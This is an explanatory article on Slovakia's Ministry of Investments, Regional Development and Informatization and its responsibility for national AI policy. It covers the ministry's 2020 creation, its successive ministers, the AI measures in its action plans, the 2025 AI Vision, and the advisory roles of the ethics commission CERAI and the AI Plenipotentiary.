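# Slovakia's Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatization (MIRRI) and AI policy

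## How the ministry came to be responsible for AI

Slovakia's Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatization (MIRRI, from its Slovak initials) began work on 1 July 2020. It manages money from European Union funds, coordinates regional development and runs the state's digital agenda. "Informatization" is the Slovak administrative term for building and running the state's digital systems and services. The ministry also leads the country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI).

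MIRRI became responsible for AI more by inheritance than by design. Its predecessor, the Deputy Prime Minister's Office, coordinated EU funds and a general digital strategy that included AI. In 2020 parliament turned the office into a ministry with the same tasks. *Slovakia AI Strategy* (Novohradska, 2021), a MIRRI official's presentation to a European webinar, describes AI policy as part of the broader digitalisation strategy and MIRRI as the coordinator of AI initiatives across the government.

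Combining digital policy and EU funds in one ministry also matters in practice, because EU money pays for much of Slovakia's work on AI. The most expensive computing infrastructure listed in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note that draws on a 2024 survey, is a supercomputer at the Slovak Academy of Sciences. It costs €79.5 million, of which €70 million comes from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's post-pandemic fund. EU money also pays for the European Digital Innovation Hubs, which MIRRI oversees and which help firms take up digital tools. A minister responsible for both areas can, at least in principle, write a measure and find the money for it.

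### The Deputy Prime Minister's Office

Slovakia had a deputy prime minister for investment, Ľubomír Vážny, from 2012. In 2016 the post expanded to include informatization. On 1 June the government approved a statute for the Deputy Prime Minister for Investments and Informatization and another for the deputy's office. MIRRI's *Štatút Ministerstva investícií, regionálneho rozvoja a informatizácie Slovenskej republiky* (2025), the government-approved document that sets out the ministry's tasks, lists both statutes in its repeal clause. Peter Pellegrini, later Slovakia's president, was the first to hold the expanded post, and Richard Raši succeeded him in 2018.

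The office coordinated EU funds for the whole government, gave out its own subsidies under a 2018 act and had a say over other ministries' IT, though it is less clear how much influence it had in practice. In May 2020, every state IT project above €1 million needed the office's approval, according to *New rules for public IT projects* (Dohnal, 2020). A new directive from the office also required state bodies to split projects into smaller parts, test them in stages and publish the designs before calling for tenders. But the directive set no fines for non-compliance, and Dohnal noted that two previous governments had had very similar plans.

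### The 2020 amendment

Igor Matovič's government took office that March with an anti-corruption programme and wanted a stronger central body for state IT. According to The Slovak Spectator's *New government promises a new era in state IT*, past failures were usually blamed on weak cooperation between ministries and a shortage of experts in the administration who could judge what suppliers proposed and delivered. The government's solution was to create a full ministry. Veronika Remišová, who was to lead it, described its goals as "Save, make it more effective, simplify it and get rid of bureaucracy."

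The legal step was an amendment to the Competence Act, the law that divides tasks among Slovak ministries. Parliament passed it on 14 May 2020 as Act No. 134/2020, and the provisions on the new ministry took effect on 1 July. The text is in the state's collection of laws, as Zbierka zákonov's *Zákon, ktorým sa mení a dopĺňa zákon č. 575/2001 Z. z* (2020). Its new section 10 makes MIRRI the central state authority for:

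- (a) managing, coordinating and supervising the use of EU funds;
- (b) investments, meaning strategic planning and the coordination of projects, together with the domestic side of the UN's Agenda 2030;
- (c) coordinating the preparation of regional development policy;
- (d) the central management of informatization, policy on the EU's single digital market, decisions on public money for IT in the administration, and the central architecture of the state's information systems.

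A transitional clause transferred the powers of the Deputy Prime Minister's Office to the ministry, along with the office's employment contracts, other legal obligations and the state property in its care. Any mention of the office in an older law now meant the ministry. MIRRI also gained some tasks from the agriculture ministry, as The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia will have a new ministry by summer* (2020) reported. The digital powers already existed, so the 2020 reform mostly changed the rank of the body that held them.

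Parliament gave MIRRI all of informatization, but its role in investments overlapped with that of the Government Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet. The same amendment required the Government Office to draw up a national strategic investment framework and MIRRI to draw up such a framework within its own remit.

None of the four points mentions AI. Neither does the statute, even in the version the government approved on 23 April 2025, although 26 of its tasks concern informatization and digital policy. The closest wording is a duty to coordinate "innovative and disruptive technologies" alongside the European digital strategy. Another task is to coordinate policies that reduce the harmful effects of technology on society. MIRRI's lead on AI therefore depends on treating AI as a branch of digital policy, plus whatever the government assigns to the ministry separately. That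 is a natural enough reading, but it probably makes the AI role easier to move than the EU funds, because the government could give AI coordination to another body without changing the list in section 10.

### Inside the ministry and around it

The statute sets out only the ministry's general structure of sections led by directors general, with departments and smaller units below them. It does not name a section for AI. The ministry divides the work through its internal rules, and the minister can set up a specialised unit, an expert commission or a working group without asking the cabinet. The Permanent Commission on Ethics and Regulation of AI (CERAI), which advises the ministry, dates from 2020.

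MIRRI planned much tighter control over other ministries' IT. In slides from Marek Antal's time as Remišová's deputy, it said that each ministry had previously run its own projects. Under the plan, MIRRI would actively manage projects that cross ministries, check the finances of all state IT and handle software licences centrally. The state would also build and operate the strategic components itself.

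Other ministries have kept many responsibilities related to AI, most clearly in education. The curriculum reform, listed at €95.5 million in the OECD's note, falls within the education ministry's field and brings AI-related topics into primary, secondary and vocational schooling. MIRRI has a coordinating role, and in 2021 Novohradska described an expert group on AI education that the two ministries were setting up together. The economy ministry has launched schemes with the Slovak Business Agency to help small firms adopt new technology, including AI, and worked with MIRRI and the IT Association of Slovakia on the network of innovation hubs.

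According to a 2025 account of MIRRI's plans by ITAPA, the organiser of a Slovak conference on digital government, the interior ministry is the most visible because it provides more services to citizens than any other ministry, while MIRRI funds and coordinates the systems on which those services run. Responsibility for cybersecurity is also divided. The National Security Authority (NBÚ) manages one part, and MIRRI is responsible for cybersecurity in public administration. The finance ministry keeps its powers over the state budget, whatever MIRRI decides about IT spending.

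Coordination looks weakest in health. The OECD found that the health ministry often operates independently, which holds back wider digital work.

### Four ministers

Veronika Remišová, of the party For the People, had run the Deputy Prime Minister's Office since 21 March 2020 and served as the first minister from 1 July 2020 to 15 May 2023. CERAI and the digital action plan for 2023–2026, which has AI as one of its four areas, both began during her term. Her ministry also coordinated Slovakia's response to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for a law on AI. That proposal became the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans some uses of AI, sets strict duties for high-risk systems and applies lighter transparency rules where the risk is lower. The Act applies directly in every member state, but each state has to name the authorities that will enforce it.

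Peter Balík was the next minister, serving in Ľudovít Ódor's caretaker government until it left office on 25 October 2023. None of the main digital strategies in the OECD's note began during his five months in office.

Richard Raši then returned to the portfolio, this time as a full minister in Robert Fico's government. He perhaps has the best claim to have made AI part of the ministry's work, since the 2030 Strategy, the framework document for Slovakia's digital transformation, dates from July 2019, when he led the ministry's predecessor office. After his return, MIRRI produced a roadmap in 2024 for the EU's Digital Decade targets and commissioned a new framework for coordinating digital policy, centred on a government council for digitalization. At the time of the OECD's review, Slovakia still had no separate AI strategy, and officials were merging the existing documents into one.

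Samuel Migaľ, a former television reporter, replaced Raši on 19 March 2025 and was still minister in the last week of November 2026. He entered parliament in 2023 with Raši's party, Hlas (Voice – Social Democracy), and now serves in the government as an independent. In his first months, AI became one of three declared pillars of informatization, alongside practical digital services and cybersecurity, and ITAPA reported that preparations for the EU AI Act were under way. The government filled the new post of AI Plenipotentiary in July 2025. The Slovak AI bill, which MIRRI prepared, followed in 2026.

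Migaľ kept his job as minister after the opposition moved to dismiss him in June 2026. One of its grounds was his spending on subsidies for digital transformation, according to Teraz.sk's *Opozícia podáva návrh na odvolanie ministra investícií S. Migaľa* (2026).

### Proposals to abolish or shrink MIRRI

In the autumn of 2026, an argument began inside the governing coalition about whether the ministry should exist. Tomáš Taraba, the environment minister, listed abolishing it among the possible savings in a round of budget cuts. Migaľ confirmed in September that the two had discussed the idea, according to HNonline.sk's *Migaľ potvrdil Tarabove slová* (2026).

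Andrej Danko leads the Slovak National Party (SNS), the coalition party that nominated Taraba. By 16 October, he was not ruling out making a formal proposal before the end of the year to abolish MIRRI, according to ta3's *Danko zvažuje, že navrhne zrušiť „zbytočné“ ministerstvo investícií* (2026). Two days later he said the reason was to save public money. Branislav Gröhling, who leads the opposition party SaS, also wants fewer ministries, and in ta3's *Danko chce šetriť a pripúšťa zrušenie MIRRI, ktorému šéfuje Migaľ* (2026) he promised that the opposition would call for others to be abolished too. Migaľ responded the same day with his own savings proposals, which would also affect parliament. In ta3's *Danko chce rušiť Migaľovo ministerstvo* (2026), he argued that repairing public finances requires cuts across the whole state, not just a debate about selected ministries.

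All this was only talk. MIRRI is on the list of ministries in the version of the Competence Act in force from 1 October 2024 (Zbierka zákonov, 2001), and only parliament can remove it. If parliament did, it would also have to reassign the digital powers in point (d), and responsibility for AI would presumably move with them.

The November proposal was narrower and more concrete. An amendment that came to light on 24 November would make the Office of the Deputy Prime Minister for the Recovery Plan responsible for EU funds from 2028. Tomáš Drucker, the education minister, also runs this office, which is not MIRRI's predecessor despite the similar name. According to Teraz.sk's *Úrad podpredsedu vlády by mal mať na starosti nové eurofondy* (2026), the reason was that the EU's next long-term budget is to work much like the recovery plan, which the office already handles. Migaľ objected that the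 coalition had never agreed to this. Teraz.sk's *S. Migaľ* (2026) reports him saying that Drucker had phoned him that morning to announce it.

Drucker's side had made the dispute worse by attaching the change to an unrelated bill on protection against radicalisation. Prime Minister Fico told the two ministers to settle the matter between themselves, and on 25 November Drucker announced in parliament that the amendment would be withdrawn. Slovjaková (2026) reported in *Drucker stiahne pozmeňujúci návrh, ktorý vyvolal konflikt. Na presune kompetencií ale trvá* that he still planned to submit it separately. Four days later Erik Kaliňák, a member of the European Parliament for Fico's party Smer, still defended the transfer as logical and blamed poor communication for the row, according to Teraz.sk's *E. Kaliňák* (2026).

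In early December 2026 the digital portfolio was still with MIRRI, where parliament had put it in 2020. Drucker's plan concerned only point (a), and only the EU funds of the next budget period. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *Institutional and Coordination Framework for the Digital Transformation of Slovakia* (2025), still listed MIRRI as the responsible organisation after an update on 25 November.

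Drucker's plan would still matter for AI, because it would separate the digital brief from the EU money that made combining the two useful. From 2028, the minister in charge of AI policy would have to go to another office for EU funding. Migaľ responds that his ministry has the experts to prepare the new period and now draws EU funds five times faster than before he arrived, his own figure for EU funds in general, given in Teraz.sk's *Migaľ* (2026). Digital spending seems to be going less well. In late October the government approved measures to speed it up because Slovakia risked losing EU money meant for informatization and digitalization, according to Teraz.sk's *Odobrili opatrenia na zrýchlenie čerpania eurofondov pre digitalizáciu* (2026).

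## What the strategies and action plans set out to do on AI

Slovakia sets its long-term digital aims in a strategy, and action plans turn them into measures, each with a responsible body, a deadline and a source of money. Every September the ministry reports to the government on progress. The top-level document is MIRRI's *2030 Digital Transformation Strategy for Slovakia* (2019), in which the Deputy Prime Minister's Office aimed to define a vision and leave particular measures to the action plans. The strategy divided the years to 2030 into a short-term period ending in mid-2022 and a long-term period after that, and warned that most of the work would need the support of later governments.

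The strategies also influence spending. Under Plán obnovy's *Digitálne Slovensko po aktualizácii 2026* (2026), a MIRRI analytical unit checks whether the recovery plan's digital reforms and investments fit the state's strategies, including this one.

### Why AI had no strategy of its own

In December 2018 the EU adopted a Coordinated Plan on AI, which called for every member state to write a national AI strategy. Slovakia met this obligation by counting the 2030 Strategy as its AI strategy, rather than writing a separate one, and by adding a chapter of AI measures to the first action plan, as MIRRI's *Action plan for the digital transformation of Slovakia for 2019* (2019) explains. The government approved the action plan on 3 July 2019, according to *AI Strategies in Slovakia*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

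The action plan's AI chapter looks like a late addition. The 2030 Strategy recommended only three short-term priorities: schools, the data economy and public administration. The action plan has the same three and adds AI as a fourth.

There was a reasonable case for this approach, because AI needs data, skills and computing power, which the digital strategy already covered. But the approach also meant that nobody had to set a budget for AI as a whole or decide which AI aims mattered most.

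The 2030 Strategy's own recommendations on AI fit into an annex of about two pages, and most of them concern data and law:

- On regulation, the office wanted to identify where AI should be allowed to make decisions and who would be responsible for them. It also promised a new law on data.
- On data, it planned a "public data trust" and shared pools of data, starting with transport, health and the environment.
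- For business, it proposed innovation hubs, an investment fund, simpler tax depreciation for AI investments, and "sandboxes", where firms can test new products under a regulator's supervision.
- In public administration, projects using AI methods were to create significant demand for the technology within two years.
- For research, it wanted to make it easier to bring in foreign experts.

Some of these plans moved slowly. For example, Novohradska presented a new Act on Data as work in progress in June 2021, and MIRRI was still planning one in December 2025.

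### The twelve AI measures of 2019–2022

The first action plan had twelve AI measures. In the table, "Office" means the Deputy Prime Minister's Office.

| Measure | Lead | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 Join the EU's network of AI centres of excellence | Office | June 2020 | State budget, EU funds |
| 4.1.2 Expert group on AI education | Education ministry | June 2020 | No extra cost |
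| 4.1.3 Tools for processing the Slovak language | Office | December 2020 | EU funds |
| 4.1.4 Themes for pilot projects with a social purpose | Office | December 2020 | EU funds |
| 4.1.5 Grant calls for AI research | Office | December 2021 | EU funds |
| 4.1.6 Shared university teaching on AI | Education ministry | December 2020 | State budget, EU funds |
| 4.2.1 Analysis of the rules that affect AI | Office | December 2019 | No extra cost |
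| 4.2.2 Principles for transparent and ethical use | Office | December 2020 | No extra cost |
| 4.2.3 Public opinion survey and support for the AI ecosystem | Office | December 2020 | No extra cost |
| 4.2.4 Permanent commission on ethics and regulation | Office | March 2020 | No extra cost |
| 4.2.5 Manual for firms that want to use AI | Office | December 2020 | State budget |
| 4.2.6 More company investment in AI research | Office | June 2020 | State budget |

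The timetable was optimistic, because eleven of the twelve measures were due by the end of 2020 and work had not started on any of them when the office wrote the plan. None of the entries includes a sum of money. Measure 4.2.6 is the oddest, because the office expected it to raise research investment from Slovak and foreign companies within a year, starting with a study of what was discouraging them.

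Other measures were more realistic for a country of Slovakia's size. The European Commission intended to put €50 million into the centres of excellence, and the office doubted that Slovakia could win one alone, so it hoped for a joint bid with Czechia, Hungary and Poland. The pilot projects, on problems such as tax evasion or disinformation in Slovak, were to produce first results within a year and ideally run for five years. The university courses would be in English and partly online, to attract foreign students and keep Slovak ones from leaving.

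The clearest success is measure 4.2.4, the creation of CERAI in 2020. It probably missed its March deadline, since the OECD credits its founding to MIRRI, which began work only in July. Two other groups took longer. In June 2021, Novohradska said the ministry "will" set up the advisory group on regulation, which was due in 2019. The education group was still being formed a year after its deadline. The next plan listed the opinion survey, which the office had wanted to run through chatbots, again as a task for 2023, so either it never took place or the ministry wanted a new one. It is harder to tell what became of the grant calls, the manual and the ethical principles.

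Some related measures elsewhere in the plan have clearer outcomes. The office wanted a national platform for AI research and use by the end of 2019, and the OECD dates AIslovakIA, which fills that role, to the same year. A website where public bodies can post problems for outsiders to solve, modelled on the American challenge.gov, was running by the time of the second plan. When the office wrote the plan in 2019, Slovakia was one of the last four EU countries without a network of digital innovation hubs. The European Digital Innovation Hubs were due by the end of 2020, but the OECD dates their start to 2024.

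### One measure from text to outcome

Measure 4.1.3, on tools for the Slovak language, passed through several documents without being completed. Such tools need a corpus, a large, organised collection of text or speech in the language. Slovak has few speakers, so commercial developers have less reason to build one. In the 2019 plan, the office proposed a central mechanism through which researchers and companies would share corpora, methods and algorithms. The tools would first make Slovak regulations easier to follow, and later automate some dealings with public offices, hospitals and schools.

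The mechanism was due on 31 December 2020 and was to use EU money. None of the twelve AI measures in the next action plan continues it. In the AI Vision of December 2025, MIRRI proposed to "initiate" a national data corpus, starting with laws and official decisions. The first version of the text corpus was due by the end of 2026, six years after the mechanism's deadline.

The ministry had to start again, so the central mechanism, which was the state's responsibility, evidently had not provided what it needed. Researchers may well have built useful Slovak tools in the meantime. The old measure had no budget figure or intermediate steps, so there was little to show that it was falling behind schedule.

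### The action plan for 2023–2026

The second plan, MIRRI's *Akčný plán digitálnej transformácie Slovenska na roky 2023* (2023), again has twelve AI measures, but most of them now have yearly milestones, a way of measuring results and an estimated cost. The ministry also said in the plan that it wanted to do more than check whether each task was done. It leads all twelve measures.

Five are about spreading knowledge of AI:

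- courses for professionals outside IT, with more than 200 graduates by 2026 (€50,000);
- a course for the general public, with more than 2,000 graduates (€100,000);
- courses for health workers, with more than 40 graduates and a set of online materials (€400,000);
- a publicity campaign that includes the survey (€180,000);
- an "AI point", a web page of documents and tools (€3,000 a year).

The rest cover at least five trade and research missions abroad (€75,000), participation in European initiatives, training in data skills, regulatory sandboxes, continued support for CERAI, and a governance model for AI and data in public bodies. The ministry budgeted €600,000 of EU technical support for an analysis of that model and €50,000 for early work on the sandboxes.

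The costs MIRRI could estimate total about €1.5 million over four years, two fifths of it for the governance analysis. A separate measure adds €550,000 in membership fees for the Centre for AI, the association behind AIslovakIA. Together, these amounts are very small next to the €79.5 million supercomputer, though other programmes pay for research and for firms' investments. Training would cost about €50 for each graduate of the public course, but up to €10,000 for each health worker if the ministry only just met its target.

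Two measures seem to be behind schedule. The governance analysis was due in 2023, and public bodies were to have the new governance model by 2026, but in December 2025 the ministry still listed the lack of a central authority among the main problems with AI in the state. Work on the sandbox was to begin in 2025 and produce interim results in 2026, but the AI Vision expects a fully working system only at the end of 2027.

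The annual reports should have caught such delays, but the monitoring seems to have applied little pressure. The first report went to the government's council for digitalization, which monitors the plan, on 26 September 2023. According to MIRRI's *Záznam z XXIV. zasadnutia členov Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky* (2023), a ministry official introduced it and all 24 voting members agreed to send it to the government. The minutes record no discussion. Other ministries had not commented on the report beforehand because it counted as information only. According to MIRRI's *Záznam XXVII. zasadnutie RV SR* (2024), the council took up the next report, on measures due by 30 June 2024, under a rule that treats an unreturned ballot as consent.

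### The informatization concept and the EU's target

The National Concept of Public Administration Informatization, a separate document from 2021, covers the state's own IT. The OECD describes it as the framework for digital and data changes in the administration, including the move to cloud services. It is linked to AI partly through the EU's Digital Decade programme. At the September 2023 meeting, the council recommended updating the concept once Slovakia had approved its national plan for that programme.

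MIRRI's *Vnútroštátny plán Digitálnej dekády za Slovenskú republiku* (2024) repeats the EU's main target in this area, which is that at least 75% of firms in the EU should use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. This is a weak target for AI, because a firm that only rents cloud storage could count towards it. It also doesn't cover public offices.

At the same council meeting, Ľubor Illek of the association Slovensko.Digital said that the special crisis management for overdue parts of the concept was not working. Martin Bezek, the ministry's state secretary, answered that the next progress report, due in March 2024, would show which measures had improved. Illek replied that this was not a concrete answer.

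### What the OECD and the Commission found

The OECD called Slovakia's AI plans "detailed, comprehensive and embedded in international frameworks", even without a dedicated strategy. But this is mainly an assessment of the documents. The OECD's country note is based on a survey and interviews about what governments were doing, and it lists funding for the 2030 Strategy, the 2023–2026 plan and the informatization concept as "Not reported". Slovakia also reported no use of AI in agriculture or forestry.

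*Slovakia public sector dimension AI strategy*, from the European Commission's AI monitoring service, AI Watch, examines the public administration side of the first action plan. It describes plans more than results, and highlights the innovation laboratories, which were to test new public services with companies and universities, and a larger data office, which was to get public-sector data published.

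The Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index is a better guide to results, although it measures digital development in general. Slovakia ranked 20th of 28 countries in 2018 and 23rd of 27 in 2022. It scored 27.8 for firms' use of digital technology, against an EU average of 36.1, and MIRRI acknowledged that the country had been losing ground to the average on this measure since 2018. The first plan therefore coincided with a relative decline, but the pandemic took up much of that period, and a few AI measures without budgets could hardly have changed a national ranking.

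### The AI Vision

The AI Vision, dated 18 December 2025, was the first public result of the work on a single AI strategy. MIRRI wrote it with the AI Plenipotentiary, Radoslav Štefánek, and called it an input to expert discussion rather than a final strategy.

Štefánek reviewed how ready the state was for AI from September to November 2025. He held more than 20 meetings with the heads of ministries and other central bodies, including the interior, health and transport ministries and the nuclear and procurement regulators. Three round tables with experts followed up on children's safety online, data centres, and language models for public administration.

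MIRRI's *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* calls the current situation "islands of excellence in a sea of systemic fragmentation". The interior and agriculture ministries and the competition authority had started AI projects of their own, but the review found the same obstacles across the administration:

- Each ministry bought AI separately, so the state missed bulk discounts and risked ending up with incompatible systems. No central authority coordinated the purchases.
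- State registers were full of unstructured and faulty data that machine learning could not use without cleaning.
- The state had no infrastructure with enough computing power and security to run public services with AI.
- Officials either avoided AI for fear of breaking data protection law or used public tools without any safeguards.

The ministry was unusually blunt about this, at one point writing of "ministerial feudalism". Its language is stronger than its evidence, which comes from interviews with senior officials, and it gives no calculation for its claim that separate purchasing costs the state millions of euros. The basic complaint is still plausible, since governments had been trying to stop ministries running IT on their own since well before 2020.

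Up to a third of private firms that had chosen digital transformation were also taking steps towards AI, but many companies at the core of the economy had not finished basic digitalization. Many industrial managers were unfamiliar with using data, and training on it attracted roughly half the usual interest.

The ministry's response has six pillars.

**Infrastructure.** Slovakia would use its nuclear and hydroelectric power to attract large data centres. Investors would get a site, energy and a network connection as a package, along with faster permits. The state would also look into building its own secure cloud for sensitive data.

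The **public administration** pillar contains the data corpus, a language model adapted to Slovak, central purchasing of licences, and automation of routine work such as sorting post and reading invoices.

Vouchers would help industrial firms pay for AI systems. In return, each firm would add its anonymised data to a shared dataset for its industry.

MIRRI would write a new law to protect minors online, and it prefers a minimum age of 16 for social media. CERAI might give opinions on major state AI projects.

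Civil servants would take a compulsory basic course and get ten simple rules for using AI safely. Start-ups would get computing time through the innovation hubs.

The many partners listed for international cooperation include Germany on industrial AI, France on open language models, and South Korea and Japan on robotics.

The package's six pillars include some proposals to act and others only to explore an option.

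### Adapting a model instead of building one

In the second pillar, MIRRI proposed fine-tuning existing open models on state data and rejected training a Slovak base model from scratch.

A language model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. Training starts with random weights. The model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a real text, and the training program measures how little probability the model gave to the right answer. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text takes a great deal of computing and produces a base model with a general command of language.

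Fine-tuning starts from those finished weights and continues the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller, more specialised set of texts, in this case Slovak laws, official decisions and other cleaned state documents. The model keeps most of its general abilities and gets better at the vocabulary and conventions of Slovak administration. Because the developers of open models publish the weights, the state could do this on its own machines without sending data to a foreign company. Štefánek summarised the approach in TASR's *Informatisation Ministry Presents Its AI Vision for Slovakia*: "we'll use the best global models and teach them the Slovak language".

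Fine-tuning an existing model is probably the right choice for a small country, and MIRRI expects it to cost a fraction of training a new one. But companies keep many of their strongest models closed, so the open models are not always "the best global models". A fine-tuned model can also still get facts wrong, and laws change after training ends. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers. MIRRI recommends this method to industrial firms, but its plan for the state's own model relies mainly on fine-tuning and a clean corpus.

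Fine-tuning was to begin by the end of 2026 on the state's own infrastructure, which the same document describes as inadequate. The pilot data centre is due a year later, so the first training would presumably have to run on an existing supercomputer.

### Three phases and the missing strategy

The AI Vision has three phases, and each should begin only after the previous one has met its main milestones.

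| Phase | Deadline | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules and capacity | End of June 2026 | National AI strategy to the government; central team of AI experts; ten rules for officials; system for approving AI purchases; survey of data centre sites |
| 2. Infrastructure, data and pilots | End of 2026 | Pilot projects; cleaning of selected registers; first Slovak corpus and start of fine-tuning; preliminary contracts for data centres; AI and data legislation in force |
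| 3. Expansion | End of 2027 | AI assistants across the administration; automated routine work; pilot data centre in operation; working sandboxes; evaluation |

MIRRI's first and most important task was to collect comments on the AI Vision, rewrite it as a national AI strategy and submit it to the government as a binding document. Only government approval would settle the mandate for central coordination, the funding and each ministry's tasks. Without it, other ministries would not be obliged to stop buying AI on their own. ITAPA's *Diskusia rozvoj AI v podmienkach Slovenska* describes the strategy as still in preparation, but this conference summary is undated, so it does not show whether the government adopted the strategy by the June deadline. Part of the second phase depends on the Slovak AI bill, which proceeded separately.

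The AI Vision has no total budget. MIRRI planned to combine competitive EU programmes with structural funds, private partners, venture capital and loans from the European Investment Bank. It admitted that Slovakia had drawn too little from the competitive programmes. The structural funds include those for the next EU budget period, which Drucker wants to move to his own office. MIRRI would support only projects that could show a return in money, time or efficiency.

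Separately, in February 2026 the ministry opened a public consultation on AI CyberLab, a national laboratory that would develop and test AI for cybersecurity. It is meant to help protect critical infrastructure by detecting threats sooner and preventing incidents. The state budget and Programme Slovakia, the country's main EU funding programme for 2021–2027, are to fund it. According to TASR's *MIRRI Launches Public Consultation Procedure on National AI CyberLab Project* (2026), the ministry wanted comments from academics and technology companies before it fixed the design, and expected construction to begin in early 2027 if the project was approved.

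## Who advises the ministry and coordinates AI policy

In the AI Vision, MIRRI traced many of the state's problems with AI to the lack of a central authority. Slovakia has bodies that advise on AI policy or coordinate it, but no ministry has to follow their recommendations. CERAI advises MIRRI on ethics and regulation. The AI Plenipotentiary advises the government, as does a council that brings ministries together with business, universities and civic groups.

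### CERAI

CERAI's task is to assess the ethical, social and legal questions that AI raises. Its members approved a statement of purpose, *Východiská a zameranie Stálej komisie pre etiku a reguláciu umelej inteligencie* (2021), on 25 May 2021. In it, they described the commission as independent, although MIRRI had founded it the year before. They planned to write opinions, help prepare background papers for new laws, and explain AI ethics to companies and researchers.

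According to the statement, AI should be transparent, reasonably explainable and under human control, and should not deepen prejudice or inequality. These principles are broad and hardly anyone would disagree with them, so they give little idea of what CERAI might oppose. The members signed the statement collectively, without giving their names or naming a chair.

Other sources name some of the members, who come from universities, research and business. Martin Takáč teaches cognitive science at Comenius University in Bratislava and helped create BabyX, a virtual baby that uses AI, according to ITAPA's profile *Martin Takáč*. The philosopher Juraj Podroužek, a former member according to KInIT's profile *Juraj Podroužek*, spent more than a decade in the technology industry before returning to research. Erich Šašinka's firm, EEA, develops AI for uses such as medicine and teaching. The media-monitoring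 company Monitora (2022) reproduced his entry from a map of experts on CERAI's part of the ministry website.

CERAI was much more specific on the EU AI Act. On 29 March 2022, after discussing the draft at two meetings, CERAI (2022) adopted an opinion on the practices the Act would ban and the systems it would treat as high-risk. Its main proposals were:

- The bans on subliminal manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities should cover substantial economic harm, as well as threats to fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law.
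- The conditions for police use of biometric identification, such as face recognition, should be the same whether the system works live or on recordings.
- Biometric identification in "semi-public" places, where someone controls who may enter, should count as high-risk.
- Systems that generate deepfakes should also count as high-risk, and users should still have to label the results.
- Anyone using AI to write text that could pass for human work should have to disclose it.

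The last proposal was far-sighted, because ChatGPT came out eight months later. The final Act has a narrower rule, mainly for AI text published to inform the public that no human has reviewed. The EU did not put deepfake generators on the high-risk list, and it kept the distinction between live and later identification. CERAI also welcomed a ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) that would cover companies as well as public authorities. The final Act has that ban, but the negotiators had made the change before CERAI commented. It is therefore hard to credit CERAI with any particular part of the law. MIRRI was free to ignore the opinion, and even if it had adopted every point, Slovakia was only one of 27 governments negotiating the text.

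In the AI Vision, MIRRI proposed a more practical role for CERAI. It would protect human rights when the state introduces AI, and could give opinions on national projects in which AI plays a key part. These opinions would still be advisory, but a critical opinion on a specific project, published before the ministry signed a contract, would be harder to ignore than a general statement of principles. However, the ministry promised only to examine a stronger mandate by the end of June 2026, and it does not appear to have extended the mandate since. CERAI also did not get a seat on the government's new AI council.

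### The AI Plenipotentiary

The government approved the statute of its Plenipotentiary for Artificial Intelligence on 4 July 2025. MIRRI's *Štatút splnomocnenca vlády Slovenskej republiky pre umelú inteligenciu* (2025) gives the post the status of an advisory body to the government, although one person holds it. As an adviser, the Plenipotentiary can ask a ministry to change its plans but cannot order it to. The post's purpose is to exchange expertise and support organisations working on AI, and the statute also covers relations with ministries, local government and professional bodies.

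Radoslav Štefánek was also a state secretary at MIRRI, the rank directly below the minister, and his influence probably owed at least as much to that job. He used both titles in October 2025 in *Záväzok Slovenska k ochrane detí na internete v ére umelej inteligencie*, a paper on protecting children online. According to ITAPA's profile *Radoslav Štefánek*, he led the ministry's work on state IT, innovation and cybersecurity, and had been chief executive of Slovak Railways in 2023.

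It is less clear whether he was still state secretary in 2026. The June conference programme in ITAPA's *Introduction of the AI Strategy* (2026) listed him as Plenipotentiary, with MIRRI as his institution. He also signed an article for the American Chamber of Commerce that year as Plenipotentiary only. This suggests that he had given up the state secretary post, though he may have just used the title that fitted the subject. If he did give it up, he lost his direct authority over the ministry's digital staff.

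Štefánek has mostly worked through meetings and policy papers. He held two round tables on children's safety online, on 13 August and 1 October 2025, before his review of the state's readiness for AI was finished. The AI Vision also gave him the job of issuing, as a recommendation, the ten rules for officials on using AI safely.

On 18 June 2026, twelve days before the deadline for sending the national AI strategy to the government, Štefánek presented it at a conference with Emil Fitoš, the president of the IT Association of Slovakia. In their slides, *Národná stratégia pre umelú inteligenciu (NAIS)* (2026), they acknowledged that Slovakia was not obliged to have such a strategy, although international AI rankings take one into account. They mainly argued that AI could help with the country's largest structural problems, including weak innovation, poor health care and a shortage of workers.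 The presentation did not give Štefánek or MIRRI the binding mandate they wanted, which required government approval.

He is unusually positive about regulation for someone who is also trying to attract investors. In AmCham Slovakia's *Beyond Compliance* (2026), he called the EU AI Act "a blueprint for trust" and argued that a clear legal framework would give Slovak companies a head start. The argument about trust is reasonable, but the head start is doubtful because the Act applies to companies throughout the EU, and the accompanying Slovak law is due to take effect only on 1 January 2027 (Teraz.sk, *Vláda*, 2026).

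Štefánek also argued that the real obstacle to sharing data was a lack of cooperation between the state and business, and that technical limits were often an excuse. He expected AI to change jobs more than eliminate them, with higher risks in administration and accounting.

His industrial ambitions are larger. Teraz.sk's *Splnomocnenec Štefánek* (2026) reports that he saw great potential in linking data centres with the car industry, which might one day make self-driving vehicles or humanoid robots. Slovakia's large car industry makes this less far-fetched than it would be elsewhere. But as an adviser he has no budget for it, and according to the AI Vision, the data centres were still being planned.

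### The old digitalization council

From 2016, ministries discussed digital policy in the Government Council for Public Administration Digitisation and the Single Digital Market. The minister responsible for the digital agenda chaired the council. Its members came from the ministries, other state bodies and local government. A few came from non-state organisations, including the IT Association, an employers' union, the Slovak Informatics Society and Slovensko.Digital, a civic group that monitors state IT.

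At the council's meeting on 22 February 2024, for example, a ministry official reported that the EU AI Act was nearly finished and would be extremely demanding for Slovakia to implement, according to MIRRI's *Záznam z XXV. zasadnutia členov Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky* (2024). Branislav Rovan of the Informatics Society wanted public education to come before regulation. Mário Lelovský, from the employers' union, had found in training courses that many teachers, pupils and older people were wary of anything called AI.

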